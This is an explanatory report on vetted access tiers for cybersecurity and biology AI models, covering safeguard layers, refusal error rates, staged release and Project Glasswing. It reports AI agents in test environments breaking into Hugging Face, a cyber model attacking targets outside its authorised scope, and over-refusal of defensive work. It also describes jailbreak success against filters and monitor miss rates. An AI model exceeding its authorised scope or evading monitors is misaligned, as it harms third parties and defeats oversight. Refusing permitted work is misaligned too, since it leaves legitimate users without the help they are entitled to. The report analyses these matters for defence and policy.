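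Rosalind Biodefense works more like a grant competition. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* asks applicants for a plan, a budget and an explanation of how they will share their results. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive and gives priority to those with a clear plan for public benefit and sharing. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds systems that screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. A refusal may only mean that other projects looked better, so it should not count as a sign that the applicant seemed dangerous.

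A user's need is harder to verify than their identity because it concerns future work. A company can promise to get permission for every test, but Anthropic has no simple way to confirm this beforehand. For the riskiest biological tools, Carter and Butchello suggest contacting a colleague who knows the project. This provides a little more assurance, though less if the colleague is involved in the planned misuse.

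### Keeping approved accounts secure

Anthropic asks organisations to confirm that they have certain security measures. For Defense Access, they must use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, and replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a secret code that lets software use the model, and replacing it stops any stolen copy from working. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require authentication that fake login pages cannot capture, and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

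Red Team Access already requires this stronger authentication, along with company email accounts, background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds a single company-wide login system and managed devices with malware protection. In both tiers, only members of the team named in the application may join.

Anthropic enforces some of these rules technically. On its developer platform, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. Administrators count towards the limits of 75 and 25 users, and if an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose special access until it removes the extra people. But for measures such as background checks, Anthropic relies largely on organisations to report truthfully. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the account, including those who do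 no security work.

OpenAI is stricter about the accounts of individual Daybreak users. They need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at login. OpenAI verifies the model of the key electronically and will not accept a login credential stored on a phone or in a password manager. Applicants must secure the account before they can start the identity check. The required settings switch off passwords and email login codes, which makes the account harder to steal, but OpenAI says a user who loses every login method and recovery key may permanently lose the account.

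OpenAI's terms for organisations that use its general models for biology focus more on insiders. They list channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. An organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. A security key stops an outsider who steals a password but not an employee who abuses a valid one, so the two threats require different defences.

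### Decisions, refusals and withdrawal

After approval, an administrator on most Anthropic business products must still assign the access to particular staff or workspaces. Daybreak is also off until someone enables it. A company can therefore limit the extra access to its security team. If an organisation asks Anthropic for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one, it receives the lower one while the review continues.

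Applicants whom Anthropic refuses can keep using its public models and may apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. In *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which describes the earlier version of the programme, Anthropic said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and offered an appeal form.

OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt when an identity check fails. If the account remains ineligible, its support staff cannot overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it. Because of the number of applications, Rosalind Biodefense does not give detailed feedback on rejected proposals, but it accepts revised ones. Some secrecy helps security because an applicant who knows exactly which check failed can prepare a better lie, but it also prevents honest applicants from correcting simple mistakes.

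Approved users can also lose access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw it "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's terms for biology are broader and let it suspend access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. Daybreak users can lose approval for something as minor as removing their only qualifying security key. They must then fix the account and repeat the identity check, and may still not regain access.

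OpenAI removed some Daybreak Blue users' access after finding a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply under the current rules, again with no guarantee of access. Rechecking them was reasonable if the original checks had not worked properly, but OpenAI's mistake disrupted approved users who had built the model into their work.

Carter and Butchello accept that, even with careful checks, vetting decisions depend on the vetter's good-faith judgement. That is a reason to give refused applicants a second reviewer. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

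### What small error rates do

Even an accurate vetter will refuse many more honest people than malicious ones if malicious applicants are rare. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and the vetter stops 90% of them but wrongly refuses 5% of the honest applicants. It therefore refuses 9 malicious applicants and about 500 honest ones.

| | Applicants | Refused | Admitted |
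|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Honest | 9,990 | about 500 | about 9,490 |

The vetter refuses about 509 people, of whom only 9 (less than 2%) are malicious, so a refusal is poor evidence that someone is dangerous. Vetting still cuts the number of malicious users from 10 to 1, but it wrongly refuses roughly 55 applicants for each malicious one it stops.

Whether these refusals are justified depends on what the access allows. If one malicious user could shut down a hospital network, 55 refusals may be justified, especially as those applicants can still use the public model. If the extra access only saves an attacker a few hours, they seem harder to justify. The result also depends on how many malicious people apply. If 100 of the 10,000 applicants were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, about 15% of those refused would be malicious, but 10 malicious applicants would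 get in.

If every refused applicant applies once more and the vetter decides afresh with the same error rates, the number of honest applicants without access falls from about 500 to 25, while the expected number of malicious users admitted rises from 1 to 1.9. In practice, the two decisions would not be independent. An honest firm that lacks a certificate would probably fail twice for the same reason, and a vetter who keeps records could recognise a suspicious applicant. Reapplication therefore helps most when the first refusal came from a clerical mistake or missing evidence.

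Nobody outside the companies has the figures needed for this calculation. Anthropic does not appear to have published approval, refusal or abuse figures for the Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI's guidance on Daybreak includes none. The available counts are for Project Glasswing, which CyberScoop reported had added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to its original 50 or so. These counts don't show how many organisations Anthropic turned away or whether any it admitted misused the model.

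Approval rates alone would not show how accurate the vetting is, because a high rate could mean that the vetter is careless or that nearly all applicants are honest. To estimate how often vetting goes wrong, a company would need to recheck a sample of refused applicants and investigate misuse among approved ones. Even then, it could miss a user who hid an attack well.

### Small, new and poorer institutions

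Wrongful refusals will probably affect some groups of users more than others. DNA synthesis companies share the concern about fair access that Carter and Butchello raised for biological AI tools. A scientist at a new laboratory in the Global South may do work as legitimate as a professor's at a famous university but lack an institutional email address or a long list of publications.

Anthropic's rules for Red Team Access can exclude skilled cybersecurity testers who are new or independent. A testing firm that opened six months ago can qualify if it has a recent CVE credit or one of the other main proofs. Without one, it is ineligible however skilled its staff are, because it has not been registered for a year. Independent experts cannot apply for this tier. The alternative route for small firms reduces the disadvantage by accepting client references and test reports in place of an expensive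 accreditation or membership of an exclusive body. But it requires four kinds of evidence, while a better-known firm needs only one.

Location and money also affect who can get access. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and the academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is only for US universities. Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must pay for a subscription and buy a security key if they do not have one. These costs are small for a company in a rich country but could deter a volunteer who maintains open-source software. Rosalind Biodefense partly offsets this by paying for access and accepting applications worldwide, although a team still has to write a convincing proposal.

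Carter and Butchello's interviewees called for flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, rather than an automated check, to review the evidence. A human reviewer can accept a sensible explanation from a scientist whose institution has no website. But a reviewer who trusts familiar names may use that discretion to help applicants who already have an advantage. One small foundation in Carter and Butchello's case studies had mostly shared its biological data with people it already knew, so it saw little need for formal checks. That approach takes little effort and may be fairly safe, but it does not help applicants the foundation doesn't know, even if their projects are good.

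Published criteria can limit this kind of favouritism if they give applicants several ways to prove the same thing. For example, a vetter could accept a grant letter, a supervisor's confirmation or a record of past work as evidence that a project is real. Carter and Butchello recommend transparent, consistently applied criteria, and one participant in their project stressed that access should be free or cheap for all legitimate users. The vetter can publish the kinds of evidence it accepts without revealing every method of detecting fraud.

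Proper vetting is expensive for small developers. An academic group may manage to confirm email addresses but struggle to keep doing so when staff leave, and checking identities and projects takes more time. Carter and Butchello therefore propose shared platforms that would vet users for many tools. Scientists could then go through one set of checks, and developers would not have to build their own. But if a shared platform wrongly refused someone, that person could lose access to many tools at once.

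A lack of trust could also limit who uses such a platform. Carter and Butchello note that some foreign scientists might find it difficult to take part if a US government body ran it. One interviewee said that some researchers may hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. Researchers who don't apply for this reason would be missing from any count of refusals.

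## How a model's safeguards change with the access tier

When a provider approves a user for an access tier, that tier determines which classifiers check the user's requests, what those classifiers block and, in some programmes, which model answers.

### What happens to a request

The provider first has to recognise that a request comes from an approved user. Anthropic's developer platform ties access to workspaces, so the same employee may have looser safeguards in one workspace and ordinary safeguards in another. OpenAI gives its cybersecurity models separate names in the API. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, an account needs separate approval to use the name "gpt-daybreak-red-latest", which points by default to the model GPT-5.6-Cyber.

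OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards for a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. A fast classifier scans the conversation for anything about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. It passes what it finds to a second model, the "safety reasoner", which compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. For Sol and the cheaper Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor activity inside the model while it produces an answer. If they detect a pattern linked to harmful content, the system pauses the answer until a separate check clears or blocks it. OpenAI also trained the models to refuse harmful requests.

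The outside layers of safeguards block ordinary users' requests for some work that is often legitimate, such as large-scale searches for software flaws by AI agents or troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. Vetted users can get help with some of this work, but monitoring continues and the riskiest requests remain blocked.

Approval in one field does not carry over to another. Anthropic changes only the cybersecurity safeguards for members of its Cyber Verification Program, so even a security team in the highest tier gets no extra help with biology. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still encounter refusals and blocks during permitted work while it refines the safeguards.

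### Looser filters or a different model

A provider can relax the filters around a model, or it can offer a different model trained to refuse less. Anthropic serves the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models in all three of its tiers and adjusts their safeguards. OpenAI does both. Daybreak Blue users get Sol without the cybersecurity filters around it, while Daybreak Red users get models that OpenAI trained specially for security work.

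In August 2026, OpenAI compared the two methods in an internal test, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The test measured how often models respond to advanced cybersecurity requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, bypassing a login, or gaining more control over a computer than a user should have. OpenAI ran each model at its highest publicly available reasoning level.

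| Model and access | Safeguards | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | Trained refusals and outside filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Trained refusals, without the outside cybersecurity filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Older specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Newer model trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made little difference because Sol itself refused nearly all the requests, leaving few for the filters to block. If Sol behaved the same way in both settings, it would have answered 2.0% of the requests, and the filters blocked about a quarter of those. OpenAI does not report how many requests it used, so the half-point difference could also be due to chance.

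In one published example, the user asked for a Mac program that would bypass the system's password store and decrypt a browser's cookies, which would be useful to a thief as well as a security tester. Sol refused with and without the filters, as did GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

The 2.0% figure is weak evidence of how useful Daybreak Blue is for its main purposes, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to intrusions. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for this work, and the filters may block much more of it than the model does. The test also counts responses without checking whether they are correct.

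The filters matter most when someone has already overcome the model's trained refusals, so the small difference does not mean they are weak. OpenAI also searched automatically for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark under the best jailbreak, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. With blocking on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after further fixes. Daybreak Blue removes much of this filtering, so the 2.0% figure may understate the danger of a stolen account, although OpenAI still monitors these accounts.

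Training a separate model also changed its abilities. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. But Sol did better on a test that combined finding flaws with writing detailed reports, and on a harder attack-building test when OpenAI limited each model to 300 turns. A Red user may still prefer Sol for some jobs.

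Adjusting filters for one customer is easier than retraining the model, because the provider can restore the filters without changing the model. A retrained model needs its own safety tests, and its weights would be more valuable to thieves. But the August results suggest that looser filters alone cannot enable advanced offensive work if the model has strong trained refusals.

### Other limits on specialised models

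A model that rarely refuses needs other limits, especially when it works as an agent that can act on computer systems. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to run agents in isolated environments, specify which systems the agents may access, and have a separate review system check risky actions before the agents take them.

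In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test that gave models a difficult task and surrounded it with easily hacked services that were off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked something outside its permitted scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when it was given the instructions.

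This training protects better against an agent that goes too far than against a user who lies. If a criminal describes a victim's network as an authorised target, the model could attack it without leaving its stated scope. GPT-6 Cyber also has OpenAI's Critical rating, so the company first offered it to selected Daybreak Red customers and, by default, accepts API requests only from approved networks. Riley reported that, at the same time, OpenAI was opening the less capable GPT-5.6-Cyber to everyone in the Red tier.

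### Which biology questions belong in which tier

A biology programme needs a way to separate knowledge that nobody should get from a model, knowledge that approved researchers may need, and ordinary science. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a division and tests models against it with 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts, which went through three rounds of expert review.

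| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain high-risk pathogens | Nobody, apart from specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including basic questions about risky topics | Everyone |

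Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. In most cases, a panel of three other models judged whether the reply contained what the user had requested. Answers counted even if they included warnings.

Models differed most in under-refusal, or answering requests they should have refused. On the 398 prompts that models should refuse to answer for the public, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Over-refusal was less common. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. Their mistaken refusals were concentrated on harmless questions close to dangerous topics.

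The four models that refused most still answered some prompts they should have refused, and 42–45% of those prompts came from a single theme in the Catastrophe Avoidance set. Marshall and colleagues withhold the theme's name for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. A model can therefore have a high average score and still fail on some of the most dangerous material.

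Sonnet 4.6 also shows why one setting cannot suit every user. It answered about 14 of the 398 restricted prompts on average, so it must have refused at least 134 or so of the 149 in the middle set. Those refusals are correct for the public, but under the BioTIER policy they would be mistakes for a verified researcher. Loosening the safeguards on all the restricted prompts would also be wrong, because the 249 most dangerous should remain blocked. Marshall and colleagues tested only default public behaviour, so their results do not show whether any company's research tier makes this distinction properly.

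Stronger safeguards need not hinder ordinary science. In a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on restricted prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between May and July 2026, while its answers to harmless prompts hardly changed. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% over the same period. SecureBio attributes such shifts to developers changing their safeguards after release, in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Test results may therefore soon go out of date.

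Yes-or-no scoring also hides partial answers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) used 47 groups of three research prompts, with the same task in each group and only the biological risk changed. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. At the dual-use level, nine of 18 models hedged but gave some help. If that help includes the useful part of an answer meant for verified researchers, the tier has failed, even though the reply sounds cautious.

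### Why public safeguards still matter

Someone who fails vetting can still use the public model, so a tier limits misuse only as far as the public model's safeguards hold. Sol refused nearly all the requests in OpenAI's August test, but other tests show that it can do a good deal of advanced security work. A person who got around its safeguards would gain much of an approved user's capability without applying.

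OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's monitoring system on deliberately difficult examples, and it caught 94.8% of the risky cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. A serious cyberattack requires many requests, so the system has many chances to stop it. If the system had an independent 19.4% chance of missing each request, three in a row would get through less than 1% of the time. But the misses may not be independent, because a trick that works once may work again. OpenAI therefore concentrates on jailbreaks that work across many requests. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards and expect further testing to find more.

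People can also use another company's model. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 restricted BioTIER prompts by itself, and adding more models raised the total only to 388. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1%. SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight ones, and argues that strong safeguards on a few closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are freely available.

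That conclusion depends on the quality of the answers, which BioTIER does not measure. A permissive model may give incomplete or incorrect instructions, so a restricted model that gives better ones could still make an important difference.

### The cost of blocking defenders

Stricter public safeguards stop more misuse but also block more legitimate work. Many cyberdefenders have faced high refusal rates across leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. The cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on its earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this inconveniences harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The weaker model may be enough for a simple question but not for a task that needs Sol's full ability.

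In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse authorised defensive work, using 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. This figure includes answers that were evasive or too general to be useful. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (changing settings to make attacks harder), 34.3% of those for malware analysis and none of those for log analysis.

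The wording of the prompts explained part of the difference. The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", but 11.2% of the others. Telling the model that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of prompts with such a statement, but only 13.7% when Campbell and colleagues gave them the same tasks without it. Attackers also claim to be security researchers, so a model may have learned to associate these claims with jailbreaks.

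This supports the use of access tiers, because anyone can type a claim of authorisation, but a provider can check an account before relaxing the model's safeguards. The exact rates may not apply to current models.

Refusals can disrupt automated agents more than they disrupt people. A person can reword a question or do the task by hand, while an agent may stop halfway through a repair. If an agent needed ten answers and each request had an independent 12.2% chance of refusal, it would get all ten about 27% of the time. Real refusals cluster by task, so an agent that only reads logs would get all ten much more often than that, and one that hardens systems would get them less often.

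Providers can refuse fewer legitimate requests without approving more people by improving the rules for public access. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging a request by its technical content instead of its topic or stated purpose. They would weigh the request's defensive value and how often legitimate users need it against its technical complexity, how directly it contributes to an attack and how much harm could follow. Under such a rule, a provider could help everyone with common hardening tasks and reserve help with developing complex attacks for approved teams.

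The balance also depends on how quickly a defender needs help. A penetration tester planning next month's work can usually wait for approval. A company that has just discovered an intruder may not be able to wait the two days Anthropic aims for with its lowest tier. It needs either approval in advance or a public model that will help it respond to the attack.

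## How release in stages gives defenders time

When a developer gives vetted defenders a capable model before anyone else, it creates a defensive window, a period in which defenders have a capability that attackers do not. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this arrangement "differential access". In cybersecurity, defenders use the window to search their software for flaws, confirm which are real, write patches to fix them, and install the patches. Attackers can exploit a flaw until its patch is installed, so the window has to be long enough for all of these steps.

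### Why defenders need a head start

A defender has to fix nearly every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Suppose, in an invented example, that a hospital's software has 20 serious flaws and that its defenders have a 95% chance of fixing each one before the window closes. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one flaw remains is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If the defenders raise their success rate to 99% per flaw, the probability that at least one flaw remains falls to 18%. To get it below 5%, they would need a success rate of about 99.75%. In a larger system with 200 flaws, a 99% success rate would still leave an 87% chance of missing at least one.

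An unfixed flaw does not always lead to a break-in, because an attacker still has to find it and build a working attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that software contains more flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. Fixing 95% of the flaws in a hospital's software may therefore protect the hospital fairly well if the attacker moves on to another target. But a capable AI model increases the number of flaws an attacker can exploit, making this protection less reliable.

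### Gans's model of the defensive window

How well defenders use a window depends on their incentives. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, and the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. During the defensive window, only the bank can search with the AI model. Policymakers choose how long the window lasts and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for.

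Gans finds that making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it. Higher liability gives the bank more reason to protect its customers, so it searches harder for flaws. But an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws soon will hurry to find one first, and the bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents.

An invented example, much simpler than Gans's model, shows how this can happen. The bank's software has one flaw. The bank finds flaws at a rate of b per month and the attacker at a rate of a, and the window lasts w months. The probability of a breach is:

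P = e^(−bw) × a / (a + b)

The first part, in which e is about 2.718, is the probability that the bank misses the flaw during the window. The second is the probability that the attacker then finds it before the bank does. A breach causes $10 million of harm. The bank can search at a rate of 1 for $1 million or at a rate of 2 for $2 million, and the attacker searches at the same rate as the bank. With these numbers, searching slowly costs the bank less if it must pay for half the harm, but searching fast costs less if it must pay for all of it.

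| Window | Bank's share of the harm | Search rate on both sides | Chance of a breach | Expected harm | Cost of the bank's search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Half | 1 | 50% | $5.0m | $1m | $6.0m |
| None | All | 2 | 50% | $5.0m | $2m | $7.0m |
| One month | Half | 1 | 18% | $1.8m | $1m | $2.8m |
| One month | All | 2 | 7% | $0.7m | $2m | $2.7m |

Without a window, full liability doubles the bank's spending but does not make a breach less likely, because the attacker speeds up as much as the bank does. With a one-month window, the bank's faster search is worth its cost because much of it happens before the attacker can respond. Gans similarly finds that the best level of liability stays the same or rises as the window gets longer, and that full liability is best if the window is long enough.

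A longer window also makes everyone else wait for the AI model. When policymakers take this delay into account, the best choice in Gans's analysis may be to withhold the model, release it in stages or release it to everyone immediately. The more valuable broad access is, the stronger the case for a short window and weaker liability. If AI progress helps both attackers and defenders search faster, staged release becomes the best choice in more situations, but the window does not need to be longer because defenders can do more each week.

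Gans's policy results apply when the bank's initial exposure is small enough, and they assume the bank can repair its own software. Much software is open source, and many of its maintainers are volunteers. A bank that uses their code could be liable for a breach without being able to speed up the repair, so stronger liability may do less good in that case than in Gans's model.

### Project Glasswing from April to October 2026

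Anthropic tested a defensive window on a large scale with Project Glasswing, which it started on 7 April 2026 with 11 partners, including Google, Cisco and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using Claude Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers had patched both flaws by the launch.

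By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total.

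A flaw in shared software can also affect organisations outside the project. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic changed its rules to let partners share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people.

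In the same announcement, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber capabilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. This was consistent with the announcement only because Fable 5's classifiers divert cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

The public therefore waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model. The window for the blocked security work had no fixed end and depended on Anthropic's classifiers and vetting. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its wider Cyber Verification Program.

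### How many flaws defenders fixed

The project's public results cover only open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
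| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, and some of those were false alarms. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, arrived at a lower figure. In Anthropic's public ledger, its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more marked as reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger listed only 15 more fixes than in September, although Anthropic had found nearly 12,000 more candidate flaws.

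The German site KIberblick compared the two counts in *Glasswing* (2026) and found that the 217 flaws are part of Anthropic's 629. The larger figure includes every flaw that maintainers have patched since the report, even if they never replied. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded the larger figure as 421 in September, so it grew by 208 in about two months while the ledger gained 15 fixes. The ledger probably lags behind the repairs, and 629 seems the better estimate.

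Even that is a small share, though partly because so many reports were new. More than 4,600 of the ledger's 7,349 entries appeared between September and November, and maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also has too few people to check everything its models find. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, reports that Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The new service lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which shifts work from Anthropic to them.

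Some reports are not worth a maintainer's time. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed, but that figure includes known flaws and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic. Of these, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still needed a decision. Claude also tends to overstate how severe flaws are. Among flaws that had ratings from both Claude and maintainers in September, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way.

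These counts may omit the most important repairs. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products, and KIberblick notes that those fixes do not appear in the ledger. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they did not have to wait for volunteers. These businesses resemble the bank in Gans's model, but Opus 4.7 was public, so they did not need exclusive access to make the repairs.

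In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic has released too few details for outsiders to check its claims. If he is right about the model, attackers could already find many of the same flaws with other tools, so keeping Mythos from them gained defenders little time.

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had overstated the danger. Attackers might also have exploited so few because defenders fixed the flaws early, or because the flaws were unattractive targets. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the flaws with similar ones that nobody fixed early.

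### Delayed releases at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra by about four weeks. On 7 August, it paused some work on the model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company also tightened its restrictions on testing the model. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September without its most advanced cyber functions.

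A few days into the delay, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios noted that this model had reached only OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, while Astra was rated Critical. Defenders could prepare with the weaker model, but they may have missed flaws that only Astra could find. Defenders get the full benefit of a delay only if some of them can use the delayed model during it. Selected Daybreak customers got GPT-6 Cyber, the security version of Astra, only in November, two months after the public release.

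At the end of September, OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

Anthropic has gone further by pausing the general release of all new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the pause on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. At the start of December it was still in force, with no end date. Amodei also delayed the initial training of the company's next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that this delay was mainly to protect model weights from theft and improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend.

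The pause on releases depends on Anthropic's filters rather than on how many flaws defenders have fixed. It could still give defenders time, because Anthropic has said that members of the Cyber Verification Program will get new models as they appear. If the company does this during the pause, vetted security teams will have those models before the public does.

### How soon attackers catch up

A developer controls only its own release date. Anthropic's estimates of its lead have varied. In April it expected similar capabilities to spread within six to eighteen months, according to the Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026). By June it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. In November, Amodei wrote that leading US developers were "rarely more than a few months apart".

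OpenAI seems to have caught up sooner. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step of a cyber range, a simulated attack on a computer network. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed similarly. SecureBio was testing GPT-5.5 in May, so a model comparable by this measure existed within two months of Glasswing's launch. Similar performance in a simulation does not prove that GPT-5.5 finds as many unknown flaws in real software as Mythos Preview does.

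If a rival developer hosts its model with strong safeguards, defenders may keep their head start, because most attackers still cannot use the model's full abilities. Attackers gain much more from an equally capable open-weight model. In June, the newsletter writer instantial argued in *authorized speed* that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 already let attackers avoid the risk of leaving records with a provider. That may be true, but instantial does not show that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos at finding flaws.

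Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight gap (5 to 22 months) and SecureBio's (about four months) do not measure the ability to find and exploit software flaws. The most important figure here is the time between Mythos Preview and the first equally capable model without safeguards, which nobody appears to have published.

If the gap is about four months and a developer begins vetting defenders on launch day, two weeks of paperwork would use up more than a tenth of that time. Anthropic added most of Glasswing's members eight weeks after the start, so they had a much shorter head start than the first 50.

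### From a patch to a protected system

Defenders can find a flaw in time but still fix it too late. In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by then. If the average counts only patched flaws, it leaves out those that take longest to fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

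Users also need time to install a patch. According to Moneywise, banks can take days or weeks to test an update and install it on all their systems. Meanwhile, hackers can study the patch to find the flaw in the old code and attack systems that still run it. By convention, the software industry waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of the flaw, but hackers may already have learned them from the patch.

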